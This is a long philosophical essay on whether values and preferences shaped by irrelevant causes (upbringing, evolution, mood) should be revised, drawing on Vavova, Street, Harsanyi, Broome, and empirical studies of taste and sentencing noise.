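### Vavova's principle

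Vavova's own proposal starts from a thought experiment. A volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and is convinced enough that it works to buy her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email to say that half the videos contained subliminal cues that pushed viewers towards one reading of the data, and that they can't disclose which half she was in. It would be absurd for her to reply that pet therapy works and she believes it does, so she must have been lucky. She has evidence of about a 50 percent chance that a hidden cue influenced her, whereas for an experimenter such influence is only a bare possibility.

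Vavova draws from this the Good Independent Reason Principle. To the extent that a person has good independent reason to think they are mistaken about a claim *p*, they must revise their confidence in *p*, insofar as they can. The reason is independent if it doesn't rest on *p* itself or on the arguments and evidence for *p*. "Mistaken" covers being wrong, irrational, unreliable or overconfident. The principle doesn't specify how far or in which direction to revise, because nobody can correct for an influence without some idea of what it did. Parents' views, for example, may lead one person to become liberal like her parents and another to become a firm atheist because his parents were devout.

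Under this principle, Cohen probably should have worried. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind. If there is a fact about the distinction, one group was wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. But suppose he had known that W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard, was irresistibly charismatic and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was a bore. Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly, and Cohen could have kept his belief. Vavova doesn't claim that the two men were like this.

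She rejects a stronger principle, on which people must revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess the distinction independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, leaving him nothing to assess it with. Under her own principle, he doesn't have to revise his beliefs, but he gets no reassurance about them either.

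This test counts against Ines's preference for helping people alive now, because that preference depended on which case she heard first. If one of the two rankings is correct, she is in much the same position as the volunteer with the puppy. The result is less clear for the wild valley. If Ines thinks that people from towns judge valleys as well as people from farms do, she is in Cohen's actual position. If she has independent evidence that farm children learn things about valleys that town children miss, she may keep the preference. Kirwin would add that a contingent history can give a person access to real value.

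She may not be able to tell which of these is true. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a discovery a "gray case" if it causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that a gray case can still give a person a practical reason to act. For Ines, a sensible response might be to spend a week with people who grew up in the nearest town before she signs the will.

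### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The origins considered so far differ from person to person. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) bases an origin argument against value realism on influences that nearly all humans share. Her argument is conditional on an evolutionary account that she calls speculative in its details.

Its premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. People almost everywhere think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Opposite judgements are possible, such as that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, but hardly anyone holds them. Creatures that did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to treat help from another chimpanzee as a reason to help in return.

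Street thinks that natural selection influenced our moral judgements indirectly, and not by giving people genes for particular moral opinions. Selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and these tendencies shaped the judgements that people later put into words. People can reject a tendency on reflection. But she thinks that if humans had evolved more like lions, with males feeling that they ought to kill offspring that weren't their own, our considered judgements would have been very different too.

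The realist then has to explain how this influence relates to independent truths about value. On the first horn of the dilemma, the realist denies any relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive by luck, but it would be much more likely to end up somewhere else. Likewise, if there is no relation, most of our judgements about value are probably false.

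A realist might hope that reflection can guide people's values toward the truth. Street replies that when people reflect on their values, they assess some of their evaluative judgements in the light of others. If natural selection distorted all of these judgements, the ones people rely on to assess the rest are distorted too. Reflection may then make their values more consistent without bringing them any closer to the truth.

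On the second horn, the realist claims that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested something similar when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with a cheetah's speed. Street treats the realist's claim as a scientific hypothesis and argues that another hypothesis is better. A Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect, a hand pulls back from a hot surface, and a person who receives help feels that she should return it. In each case, a mechanism links a circumstance to a response that tended to help ancestors reproduce. This explains why people feel they should return favours, whether or not it is true that they should. Street considers this explanation simpler and clearer than the realist's, and more informative about why people make these judgements and not others.

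A subjectivist doesn't face the dilemma in this form. On that view, value depends on attitudes that evolution helped to produce, so there is no lucky coincidence between our attitudes and independent values to explain.

Realists such as David Enoch answer the charge of coincidence by arguing that if survival is at least somewhat good, a process that makes creatures want to survive will push their values in roughly the right direction, even though it never detects value. The weakness is that selection would have made us believe survival is good whether or not it is. But the realist could make a similar complaint about the boat, because we can say the wind blew it off course only if we have some idea where Bermuda is. Vavova's principle doesn't help either side here, because someone who sets aside every judgement about value has no independent standpoint from which to decide whether evolution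 misled them.

Mogensen rejects arguments like Street's, which rely on natural selection's indifference to moral truth. His own argument relies instead on the accidents of human ancestry, which he illustrates with the whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tail flukes and fish have vertical tail fins, but horizontal ones are no better for life in the sea. Whales have them because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Mogensen argues that if human morality likewise reflects which animals we happen to descend from, this can undermine moral beliefs. He connects the argument to his view about disagreement, on which lions that could reflect would disagree with us somewhat as Cohen's colleagues at Harvard disagree with him.

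### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

Philosophers who think evolution can discredit some moral beliefs disagree about how many. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that there is at least one important principle it doesn't discredit. They began with a problem that Henry Sidgwick left unsolved in the nineteenth century. It seems rational for people to pursue their own good and also to give everyone's good equal weight, but the two often conflict.

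De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that evolution explains only one side of this conflict. Creatures that favoured themselves and their relatives had more descendants, so we would expect to find self-interest and family loyalty compelling whether or not they were justified. A creature that cared as much about a distant stranger as about its own child would have had fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore attribute belief in impartial benevolence to reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, but people can also use it on questions unrelated to survival, such as those of advanced mathematics.

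If they are right, testing preferences by their origins can give the opposite result from testing them by how many people share them. Nearly everyone prefers their own child's welfare to a stranger's, and far fewer people give the two equal weight, but the common preference would lose its authority when tested by its origins.

Guy Kahane replies that the argument defeats itself. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* takes a general form of debunking argument from his earlier work. It has two premises: a process that doesn't track the truth explains why we believe something, and we should abandon a belief on learning that we would hold it whether or not it was true. Someone who fears sunlight because of a virus, for example, should stop relying on that fear. Kahane applies the same reasoning to pain. Impartially benevolent people count everyone's good equally, but they still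 need beliefs about what that good is, such as that suffering is bad. Evolution explains why creatures like us would believe this about as well as it explains anything. If the argument discredits partiality, it also discredits this belief, and leaves the impartial person with nothing in particular to promote. Any way of saving the belief about suffering may also let a devoted parent save partiality.

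De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that people know pain is bad by feeling it, whereas nobody discovers a special duty to their own child just by having a feeling. That difference is real, but it shifts the argument from evolution to what we can learn from experience, and Street argues separately against a realist account of why pain is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's case has another gap, because even if natural selection did not produce impartial benevolence, a religious upbringing or a philosophy degree may have, and either could lead people to accept the principle whether or not it was true.

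### Which causes to keep

Suppose Ines stops trying to find out which causes of her preferences are connected to the truth, and asks only which to accept as part of herself. The economist Robin Hanson asks this question in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He thinks most people get their values from their culture, genes, experiences and perhaps some thought, and that these values are detailed enough for the world they live in. In a very different world, those values would give little guidance, and people would react more or less at random to surface features of the situation. To extend their values to such a world, they have to decide which influences to keep and which to treat as errors.

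Hanson describes two extremes. A person could embrace every random influence on every choice. If Ines chose a safe future on a gloomy day, she would become someone who values safe futures and make her later choices consistent with that. Or she could see herself mainly as a product of natural selection, both of genes and of memes (ideas and habits that spread from person to person), and make success in that process her core value. Anything about her that didn't help her descendants in the long run would be an error to remove. Most people want something in between, but Hanson doesn't see how to choose a point between the two. He finds it hard to accept every random influence, so he leans towards natural selection, though he admits that this might feel awkward.

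One reader answered Hanson with a choice between two futures. In one, his descendants are small, mouse-like animals without intelligence, which spread across the galaxy on the ships of aliens who are fond of them. In the other, they are intelligent but fewer, and live only on Earth. The animals do much better by the standard of natural selection, but the reader expects Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants. If he does, he cares about what his descendants are like as well as how many there are, and he has to decide which of their qualities matter.

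Using natural selection to decide which preferences count is also somewhat arbitrary. Selection has no purposes that Ines could fail to carry out, and being a product of it no more gives her a reason to aim at reproductive success than coming from a farm gives her a reason to farm. Nor does what spreads a person's genes always spread their memes. A childless monk who writes a hymn that people sing for eight centuries spreads his memes very successfully without passing on his genes.

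Another reader objected to the search for a line. Someone can admit that their values are an accident of their biology, time and place, and still apply them to distant futures because those are the values they have. The reader argued that unless there are moral facts independent of anyone's mind, this response is no less correct than Hanson's, and people can only choose between them. This seems right, and it means that an accidental origin doesn't by itself oblige anyone to give up a value. But someone who accepts most of their accidental values may still want to be rid of a few.

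### Bob's upbringing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives an example of someone in that position. Bob grew up as a Christian and no longer thinks his upbringing should influence his moral views. When he weighs the considerations for and against abortion, he tries to count only the ones he now accepts, but he doesn't notice that his upbringing still affects how much weight he gives them. He concludes that abortion is wrong and believes this follows from his present values, when it is left over from his childhood.

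Bob's judgement violates his own standard for which influences should count, so we can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether abortion is wrong. Vavova reports that Miriam Schoenfield sees Cohen's case similarly. On her view, what Cohen learned may give him reason to think that he reasoned inconsistently with his own beliefs and standards.

The example shows how arguments about the origins of beliefs differ from arguments about the origins of preferences. A realist who prefers A to B usually also believes that A is better, and this belief can be false. She can call a cause irrelevant because it has no connection with whether A is better, even if she is happy with its influence. A subjectivist has no such truth to appeal to, but he can ask whether the person endorses the influence, or would on reflection. Cohen's belief about the distinction troubled him because it might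 be false. But he had originally preferred Oxford to Harvard more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and that preference didn't need a better cause.

Subjectivists can still allow for mistakes. Street points out that on many such views a person's reasons depend on what they would judge after reflection, and people can be wrong about that. If Ines believes she would still rank caution first after a month's thought, and then learns that she ranks it first only when gloomy, she has evidence against her belief. A subjectivist can apply Vavova's principle unchanged in this case.

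Endorsement has problems too. Bob's rejection of his upbringing also has causes, perhaps a sceptical girlfriend or three years at a secular university. He could ask whether he endorses those, but at some point he will have to stop asking. An influence may also have shaped the attitudes he uses to judge it, which would make him too likely to endorse it. And what Bob says about his standards may be inaccurate. Yudkowsky remarks that he and Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word for what his morals are. Bob might disown everything he learned in church, then later find that he still cares about forgiveness and had only wanted to be rid of the guilt.

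### Deciding that a cause is irrelevant

For the realist, whether the argument works depends on its second step, the claim that the cause of a preference has no bearing on whether the outcome is good. Cohen could easily make the corresponding claim, because nobody thinks that where a philosopher studied affects whether some sentences are true by meaning alone. The claim is harder to make about preferences. Suppose a woman who went hungry as a child now ranks famine relief above a new opera house. If hunger is very bad, her childhood taught her something that well-fed people tend to underestimate, but if great art matters more than most people realise, her childhood may have left her unable to weigh it fairly. To decide whether the hunger informed or biased her, we need some view of how bad hunger is, which is a large part of what she and the opera's supporters disagree about.

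Discounting a preference because of its cause sometimes requires much less of a prior view. To dismiss the effect of the order in which Ines heard two arguments, we only have to assume that hearing the case for an outcome first doesn't make the outcome better, and people who agree about little else will grant that. The slave owner of 1800 profited from slavery, and we can be suspicious of a judgement that enriches the person who makes it before we decide whether slavery is wrong. That suspicion rests on a view about when people judge well, which applies equally to a judge who owns shares in a company whose case he is hearing.

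So people can use origin arguments on one preference at a time, as long as they hold their other views steady. An argument against all of a person's values at once leaves them no way to tell relevant causes from irrelevant ones. Ines can discount the influence of the order of the talks for reasons almost anyone would accept. To discount the influence of her gloom, she needs a view about whether gloomy people see risks more accurately than cheerful ones, which she could at least look into. To dismiss the influence of the farm, she would already have to believe that growing up beside a wild valley can't help a person see anything good about it.

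## Separating shared tastes from personal circumstances

Ines could also keep the farm and treat it as part of what she is ranking. She wants the valley wild and her neighbour from the town wants it settled, but they might agree that a wild valley is better for someone who grew up on a farm and a settled one for someone who grew up in a town. Several economists have proposed that disagreements between people generally work like this. On their view, people who seem to want different things share one deeper ranking and differ only in their circumstances and traits. In symbols,

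uᵢ(x) = U(x, rᵢ)

where x is a situation, uᵢ(x) is how highly person i ranks it, and rᵢ lists the traits and history of person i. U has no subscript because it is the same for everyone.

Suppose r measures sensitivity to noise, and U gives a party a score of 10 − 2r and a quiet evening a score of 6. U then favors the party when r is below 2 and the quiet evening when r is above 2. Maya has an r of 1, so the party scores 8 for her and she goes. Paul has an r of 4, so it scores 2 for him and he stays at home. Both can accept the same U, since Maya may well think that she would stay at home too if she were as sensitive to noise as Paul.

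U also compares Maya with Paul. From best to worst, it ranks being at a party with Maya's ears (8), a quiet evening with anyone's ears (6), and being at a party with Paul's ears (2). An extended preference is a ranking of such pairs of a situation and the kind of person in it. Hardly anyone doubts that Maya and Paul could agree about what people with different ears would choose, but people dispute whether the two would rank all the pairs in the same order.

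### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi needed a common U for his theory of impartial judgement. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he distinguished two sets of preferences that each person has. Subjective preferences are the ones a person actually has, whatever they are based on. Ethical preferences are the ones the person has, perhaps rarely, when taking an impartial view of society. Harsanyi made impartiality precise by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being put in the place of each of the n people in a society. A rational person facing this gamble would rank societies by the average score:

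W = [U(x₁, r₁) + … + U(xₙ, rₙ)] / n

where x₁ is the position of the first person, and so on. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a forum post, points out that he saw no need for a separate assumption that everybody counts equally. The equal chances already guarantee it.

If Maya and Paul share a flat and have to spend the evening together, the party scores an average of 5 and the quiet evening 6. Maya has a subjective preference for the party but an ethical preference for the quiet evening. If two more people with Maya's ears move in, the party's average rises to 6.5 and her ethical preference switches to the party. To work out these averages, she has to imagine having Paul's ears as well as his place at the party.

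In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) argues that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He takes the common function to represent the psychological laws by which someone's genes, education and experience determine what satisfies them. He admits that we know little about these laws and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. For example, he thinks he may have no way to tell whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art, which he doesn't enjoy himself, really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

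In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi called the assumption that makes these comparisons possible the "similarity postulate". Once I allow for differences in taste, education and so on between myself and another person, I may assume that we would otherwise react in much the same way. He did not think experiments could establish this, since nobody can feel another person's satisfaction and compare it with their own.

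Other economists had similar ideas. Serge-Christophe Kolm argued in 1972 that if two people's preferences differ, something about the people must explain why. If we move whatever explains the difference into the description of what they are ranking, and do the same for every other difference, their preferences become identical. Kolm called the result the "fundamental preference" of a society's members. Kenneth Arrow applied the idea to wine. He thought that if we list the ability to enjoy and discriminate between wines as a good alongside the wine itself, everyone should have the same utility function.

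George Stigler and Gary Becker made a parallel claim about behaviour in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and explain different choices by differences in prices and incomes. A person who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of another hour of it, because she has built up what they call music capital. She and a neighbour who never listens may want musical enjoyment equally, but he needs more time to get the same amount. Stigler and Becker said their thesis could not be proved directly, and defended it by what it could explain. They wanted to predict what people do, so they did not need to judge whose life was better.

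### Causes and objects

Harsanyi and Kolm both include the causes of a preference among the things that the preference is about. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. Suppose that a woman comes to care more about comfort and less about excitement as she ages. Broome scores c units of comfort and e units of excitement at age t as

(t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

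If she has more comfort than excitement, the score goes up every year, but that doesn't mean she likes getting older. If we divided the formula by t/100, she would still rank every mix of comfort and excitement the same way at any given age, but the score would go down every year, provided e is more than 1. Her age explains her preferences, but we can't tell from either formula what she thinks about her age.

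The scores for the party have the same problem. We can add 2r to all of them, or divide them all by r, without changing what anyone would choose for themselves:

| | Maya, party | Maya, quiet evening | Paul, party | Paul, quiet evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original scores** | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| **2r added** | 10 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| **Divided by r** | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On the original scores, Maya at the party is better off than Paul at home, but adding 2r reverses this. Dividing by r changes the impartial choice for the two of them to the party, which then averages 4.25 against 3.75 for the quiet evening. We can't learn which row is right from Maya and Paul's own choices, even their choices between gambles on parties and quiet evenings. So even a psychological law that predicted everybody's choices perfectly would give us a separate ranking for each value of r, with nothing to connect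 them.

Extended preferences could connect them, because someone who ranks being Maya at the party above being Paul at home is comparing the two directly. But then we need some other reason to think everyone would make this comparison the same way.

### Lives that people rank differently

Broome doubts that people would agree even if they ranked each life together with the tastes that go with it. He would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, even on the pay and conditions of British academics, because an academic has some slight chance of contributing to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Broome knows that he wouldn't value knowledge so much if he were a financial adviser, but he compares the two lives using the values he has now. He calls it "a fantasy" to think, as Kolm does, that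 people can escape the influence of a cause by including it in what they rank.

Broome also considers a better argument for agreement, which he finds in Harsanyi and Arrow. If he had all of the adviser's traits, nothing of his own personality would remain, so that life would be as good for him, or for anyone else, as it is for the adviser. Broome accepts this, but it implies shared preferences only if rational and informed people always prefer the better life. He thinks it implausible that he or the adviser is irrational or uninformed. Life contains goods of different kinds, such as knowledge and luxury, and he doubts that there is any fact about which of these two lives is better. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction makes a life good could reply that either one life contains more of it or the two are equal. But that reply assumes an answer to much of what people with different values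 disagree about.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) develops a similar example, in which Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker. Olga might think so little of bankers' preferences that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated. She and Neil would then disagree even about which career would be better for a person with Neil's tastes.

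A defender of the shared ranking can always look for another trait to explain a disagreement. If Maya and Paul have equally sensitive ears, perhaps Paul is shy. If they are equally shy, perhaps Paul once had a bad experience at a party. But if we may keep adding traits until everyone agrees, we could let r be the person's name. U(Paul at the party) would then be whatever Paul thinks of the party, and likewise for every other person and situation. Any set of preferences would fit this U, even if no two people wanted anything in common, so the claim that people share a ranking would be empty.

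The formula can be tested if we fix the list of traits in advance and measure them separately. An audiologist could test people's hearing before anyone asked them about parties. The formula predicts that people with an r of 1.5 will go and people with an r of 2.5 will stay at home, and it might be wrong. Stigler and Becker's theory is testable in the same way if they say beforehand how listening builds up music capital. But a successful test would only show that the same traits lead to the same choices. Olga and Neil could both choose exactly as such a law predicts and still disagree about whose life is better.

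### Adler's sympathetic spectators

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2014) defends extended preferences without assuming that everyone has the same ones. He thinks Harsanyi was wrong to have people rank lives by imagining themselves in them. His example is Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and wants to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Sue could have been a man or a monarch, but she probably could not have been born in the first century BC and still been Sue, so Harsanyi's method would require her to rank impossible situations. People may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how well it goes. Someone who believes strongly in punishment might rather be a criminal who goes to prison than one who gets away, even though the prisoner is worse off.

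Adler's spectators use sympathy instead, which means caring about someone for that person's own sake. Sue cares only about Cleopatra for the moment, without having to imagine being her, and asks whether she would rather Cleopatra died of a snakebite or spent the rest of her life in a Roman prison. Sympathy doesn't work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, since nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so Sue judges which of the two is better off.

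Sympathetic people need not defer to those they care about. Sue might think that a friend undervalues his health, and prefer for his sake that he live more carefully than he wants to. Adler allows this, but for readers who find it too paternalistic, he also offers a version in which a person's own self-interested preferences determine which outcomes are better for that person.

Greaves and Lederman think Harsanyi's method can survive the objection about impossible lives. A sick woman can prefer to be cured while knowing that she will stay ill, and similarly a man can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing that he is neither. They also object that Adler's comparisons between different people are beliefs about who is better off, and so can't help anyone who wants to explain well-being by preferences alone. This objection matters less for finding out what people share,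 because beliefs about who is better off can also be shared or idiosyncratic.

If spectators disagree, some rule has to combine their rankings into one. Adler suggests a Pooling Rule, on which one life is at least as good as another if and only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. Under this rule, if two spectators rank two lives in opposite orders, neither life is better and the lives are not equally good either. Adler says this may be the right result if facts about well-being depend on agreement among spectators, but he thinks other rules deserve study.

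### A veto for everyone

The Pooling Rule gives each spectator a veto. If a single well-informed person thinks education makes a life worse, the rule no longer allows us to say that an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. In a country of ten million, a view that only one person in a million holds would have about ten supporters, and any one of them would be enough. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, prove that this problem affects many other rules too. Their theorem covers any rule that combines extended preferences and meets these conditions:

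- If everyone strictly prefers one life to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- If the rule ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. It also counts every life as at least as good as itself.
- The rule's ranking of two lives depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of any third life.
- The rule treats people alike. It may give Olga extra say about Olga's life, but then it must give Neil the same extra say about Neil's.
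- The rule works for a wide variety of preferences. For any four of the lives in question, people could rank them in any combination of ways.

They show that under any such rule, every person has a veto over every comparison in the set. If one person strictly prefers A to B, the rule can't rank B above A. This follows even if the rule doesn't compare every pair of lives.

The proof builds on earlier results by Arrow, Amartya Sen and John Weymark. The conditions other than equal treatment guarantee that there is exactly one group of people such that the rule ranks A above B whenever all its members prefer A to B, and each member has a veto. If this group left somebody out, we could swap that person with a member, and the new group would need to have the same status because the rule treats people alike. But there is only one such group, so it must include everyone.

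Greaves and Lederman think the best way out is to drop the condition about third lives. They suggest starting from the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking that reverses the fewest individual preferences. If 99 people prefer the educated life and one prefers the uneducated life, the rule ranks the educated life higher, because that reverses one preference instead of 99. With three or more lives, the ranking of two of them can depend on what people think of the others. The rule also ignores how strongly people prefer one life to another, so Greaves and Lederman would want a version that accounts for strength, which they leave to others to develop.

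They doubt that extended preferences can explain well-being even if someone finds a good rule. If what is good for Neil depends on his own preferences, then other people's extended preferences ought to agree with his about his own life, and Olga's don't. Suppose we require rational people to prefer whatever is better. If they may still differ when neither life is better, the vetoes return. If they may never differ, we can't work out what Olga would rationally prefer without knowing what everyone else would rationally prefer, so the explanation is circular. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, more generally rejects the view that our information about people's well-being can come only from their preferences, because that view would leave us unable to compare different people's well-being.

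### What suits each kind of person

Maya and Paul still agree that parties suit people with an r below 2 and that quiet evenings suit people with an r above 2. Agreement like this depends on letting people's own tastes decide what suits them. Olga refuses to do that for Neil, but many people would accept it for parties. When each person can have a different outcome, this kind of agreement may be enough, since Maya can go out while Paul stays at home.

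The valley can't be wild for Ines and settled for her neighbour. They may agree that wild valleys suit people from farms and settled ones suit people from towns, and still want different things for this valley. Harsanyi's average would give them an answer if they could agree on a scale, but they would be relying on a moral principle of impartiality rather than a shared taste in valleys. The principle also covers only how well people's lives go. If Ines wants the valley to stay wild for its own sake, she could agree with her neighbour about what suits every kind of person and still not know whether the world is better with the wild valley in it.

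## How much mood, biology and life history shape judgements

Psychologists get a better idea of how much of what people want is personal by having many people judge many things, and then having the same people judge the same things again. Ines's disagreement with one neighbour over one valley can't show this, and nobody can rerun her childhood to see whether she would want something different. The studies have mostly used faces, paintings and punishments, so their results bear only indirectly on preferences about the future of the world.

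### Splitting a judgement into parts

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain the method in *Noise* (2021), using a survey in which American federal judges set prison terms for the same sixteen imaginary offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years overall and 3.7 years for Case C. Judge 3 in their table is lenient, averaging 5.0 years, 2.0 less than the overall average. If judges differed only in leniency, Judge 3 would give the offender in Case C 3.7 − 2.0 = 1.7 years. Judge 3 actually gives 4 years, 2.3 years more.

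We can write any such judgement as a sum:

judgement = overall average + item + leniency + taste + occasion

The item part is how far people in general place this case above or below the average case. Leniency is how far this judge departs from other judges across all cases. Taste is how this judge reacts to this particular case after allowing for leniency, and it would recur if the judge saw the case again. Occasion is the effect of anything that would not recur, such as a headache or the memory of the previous defendant. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the last three "level noise", "stable pattern noise" and "occasion noise".

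Judge 3's extra 2.3 years reflect some mixture of taste and occasion, and we can't work out the proportions from a single sentence. Each person therefore has to judge the same items twice. Suppose the judge forgot the case and saw it again a month later. We would attribute the extra years to taste if the judge gave 4 years again, and to the occasion if the second sentence was 1.7 years.

With enough judgements, researchers can estimate the variance of each part, which is its average squared distance from the mean. These variances add up to the total variance. For example, in a study where all the judges are equally lenient, the variances might be 0.4 for the item, 0.4 for taste and 0.2 for the occasion. We leave out the occasion because it won't recur. Taste then accounts for 0.4 of the remaining 0.8, so the personal share of the stable variance is half.

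Two correlations give the same answer. Two people's ratings have only the item part in common, so they correlate at 0.4. One person's ratings on two days have both item and taste in common, so they correlate at 0.8. Taste's share is the difference between the two correlations, 0.4, and the occasion's share is the remaining 0.2. A researcher who collected one rating per person would find the correlation of 0.4 but wouldn't know whether the other 0.6 was taste or carelessness. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, imagines people whose ratings correlate at 0.4 both with other people's and with their own a week later. These people would often disagree with each other, but they would have no stable personal taste.

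Leniency is harder to classify. Someone who gives every face a low mark may find faces unattractive, or may just give high marks sparingly. Hönekopp therefore calculates the personal share both with and without leniency.

### Faces, paintings and gambles

In each of Hönekopp's three experiments, people rated photographs of faces for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a new order.

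| | Judges | Faces | Personal share without leniency | Personal share with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 31, all white | 77, all white | 49% | 57% |
| **Experiment 2** | 31 Asian, Black and white | 60 Asian, Black and white | 56% | 65% |
| **Experiment 3** | 100 students | 54, all white | 44% | 57% |

In the first experiment, two people's ratings correlated at about 0.40, and the same person's ratings a week apart correlated at 0.74. Differences between the faces accounted for 34 percent of the total variance, personal taste for 33 percent, leniency for 13 percent and unexplained fluctuation for 18 percent. In the third experiment, people who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces longer. Hönekopp concludes that leniency is partly a real difference in liking, so the true personal share probably lies between the two columns.

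Many psychologists had written that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. They relied on a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely the average ratings of one group would match those of another group of the same size. Averaging cancels out personal taste, so alpha can be high even when individuals hardly agree. Hönekopp calculates that if 80 judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.10, alpha would still be 0.90.

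The personal share also depends on which faces people see. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces of middling attractiveness, the personal share rose to 84 percent, and with only the most and least attractive faces it fell to 35 percent. The variance due to taste was about the same in both sets, but the faces in the second set differed more in their average appeal. No single percentage therefore describes how personal beauty is, and the same must be true of preferences about the world. People asked to compare a plague with a harvest festival would agree almost completely, but the same people might agree very little when comparing two pleasant futures.

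The results for faces also do not hold for other things. In *The Idiosyncrasy of Preferences Across Domains*, Deng (2022) had 100 Americans rate the attractiveness of 42 gambles and 42 faces, and another 100 rate the same gambles and 42 abstract paintings. Each person rated every item in their set twice.

| | Correlation with own earlier rating | Correlation with group average |
|---|---|---|
| **Gambles** | 0.80 | 0.82 |
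| **Faces** | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| **Abstract paintings** | 0.63 | 0.37 |

People's opinions of paintings were fairly stable, but people agreed with one another much less. They may have agreed more about the gambles because anyone can work out roughly what a gamble is worth. For example, a 25 percent chance of winning $3 and a 75 percent chance of losing $4 loses $2.25 on average. Since Deng's participants gave both ratings in one survey, a mood that lasted through the survey would affect both ratings and look like taste.

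Judgements of character seem to be more personal than judgements of appearance. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that the shared part is larger than the personal part when people judge how masculine a face is, and smaller when they judge how trustworthy it is. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues likewise found in *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics in person perception* that the person judging affects impressions of character, such as dominance, more than impressions of youthful attractiveness. As with character, nobody can directly observe which of two futures is better, so we might expect judgements about this to have a large personal share.

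### Punishment

Judgements about punishment are closer to ethics. The survey of federal judges comes from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), which reports interviews with 264 judges, although the analysis in *Noise* covers 208. For the average case, sentences had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the mean) of 3.4 years, and two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. Leniency had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and taste and occasion together had about the same, since 2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4².

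Clancy and colleagues did not measure how much a judge changes from one day to another, so their data can't separate taste from occasion. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that taste must have the larger effect. If occasion explained all the variation, a judge sentencing the same offender on two days would give terms about 2.8 years apart on average, which they find implausible. They get better evidence from a study of bail decisions in which researchers built a statistical model of each of 173 judges and applied all the models to 141,833 cases. The models' decisions don't vary with mood, so they contain no occasion noise. Taste accounted for 26 percent of the variance and leniency for 7 percent, though some of the variance attributed to taste may come from chance decisions in the individual records used to build the models.

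Uhl, a doctoral researcher whose work the University of Cambridge has described, doubts that busy judges pay much attention to imaginary cases, and warns that researchers may mistake inattention for inconsistency. Real bail decisions don't have this weakness. Giving each judge the same imaginary cases twice would help, because carelessness should mostly show up as differences between the judge's first and second answers.

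Kahneman, Sunstein and their colleagues also studied ordinary people acting as jurors. Each person read ten cases in which a company had injured someone, and either rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, rated how severely to punish it, or set a punishment in dollars. Disagreement between people accounted for 71 percent of the variance in the outrage ratings, 51 percent in the punishment ratings and 94 percent in the dollar amounts. But when the researchers replaced each person's dollar amounts with their rank order, the last figure fell to 49 percent. People had chosen a more or less arbitrary amount for their first case and scaled the others to match, so much of their apparent disagreement about justice was about how to translate punishment into dollars.

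Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes the moral judgements in this research as widely shared, since the punishment rating of one group of six or twelve people predicts that of another group well. This is consistent with 51 percent disagreement because the ratings are averaged, as with faces. If the cases account for 49 percent of the variance, two individuals correlate at 0.49, while the averages of two groups of twelve correlate at about 0.92. So "people share this value" may mean that group averages agree or that individuals do, and group averages can agree almost perfectly even when individuals agree only moderately.

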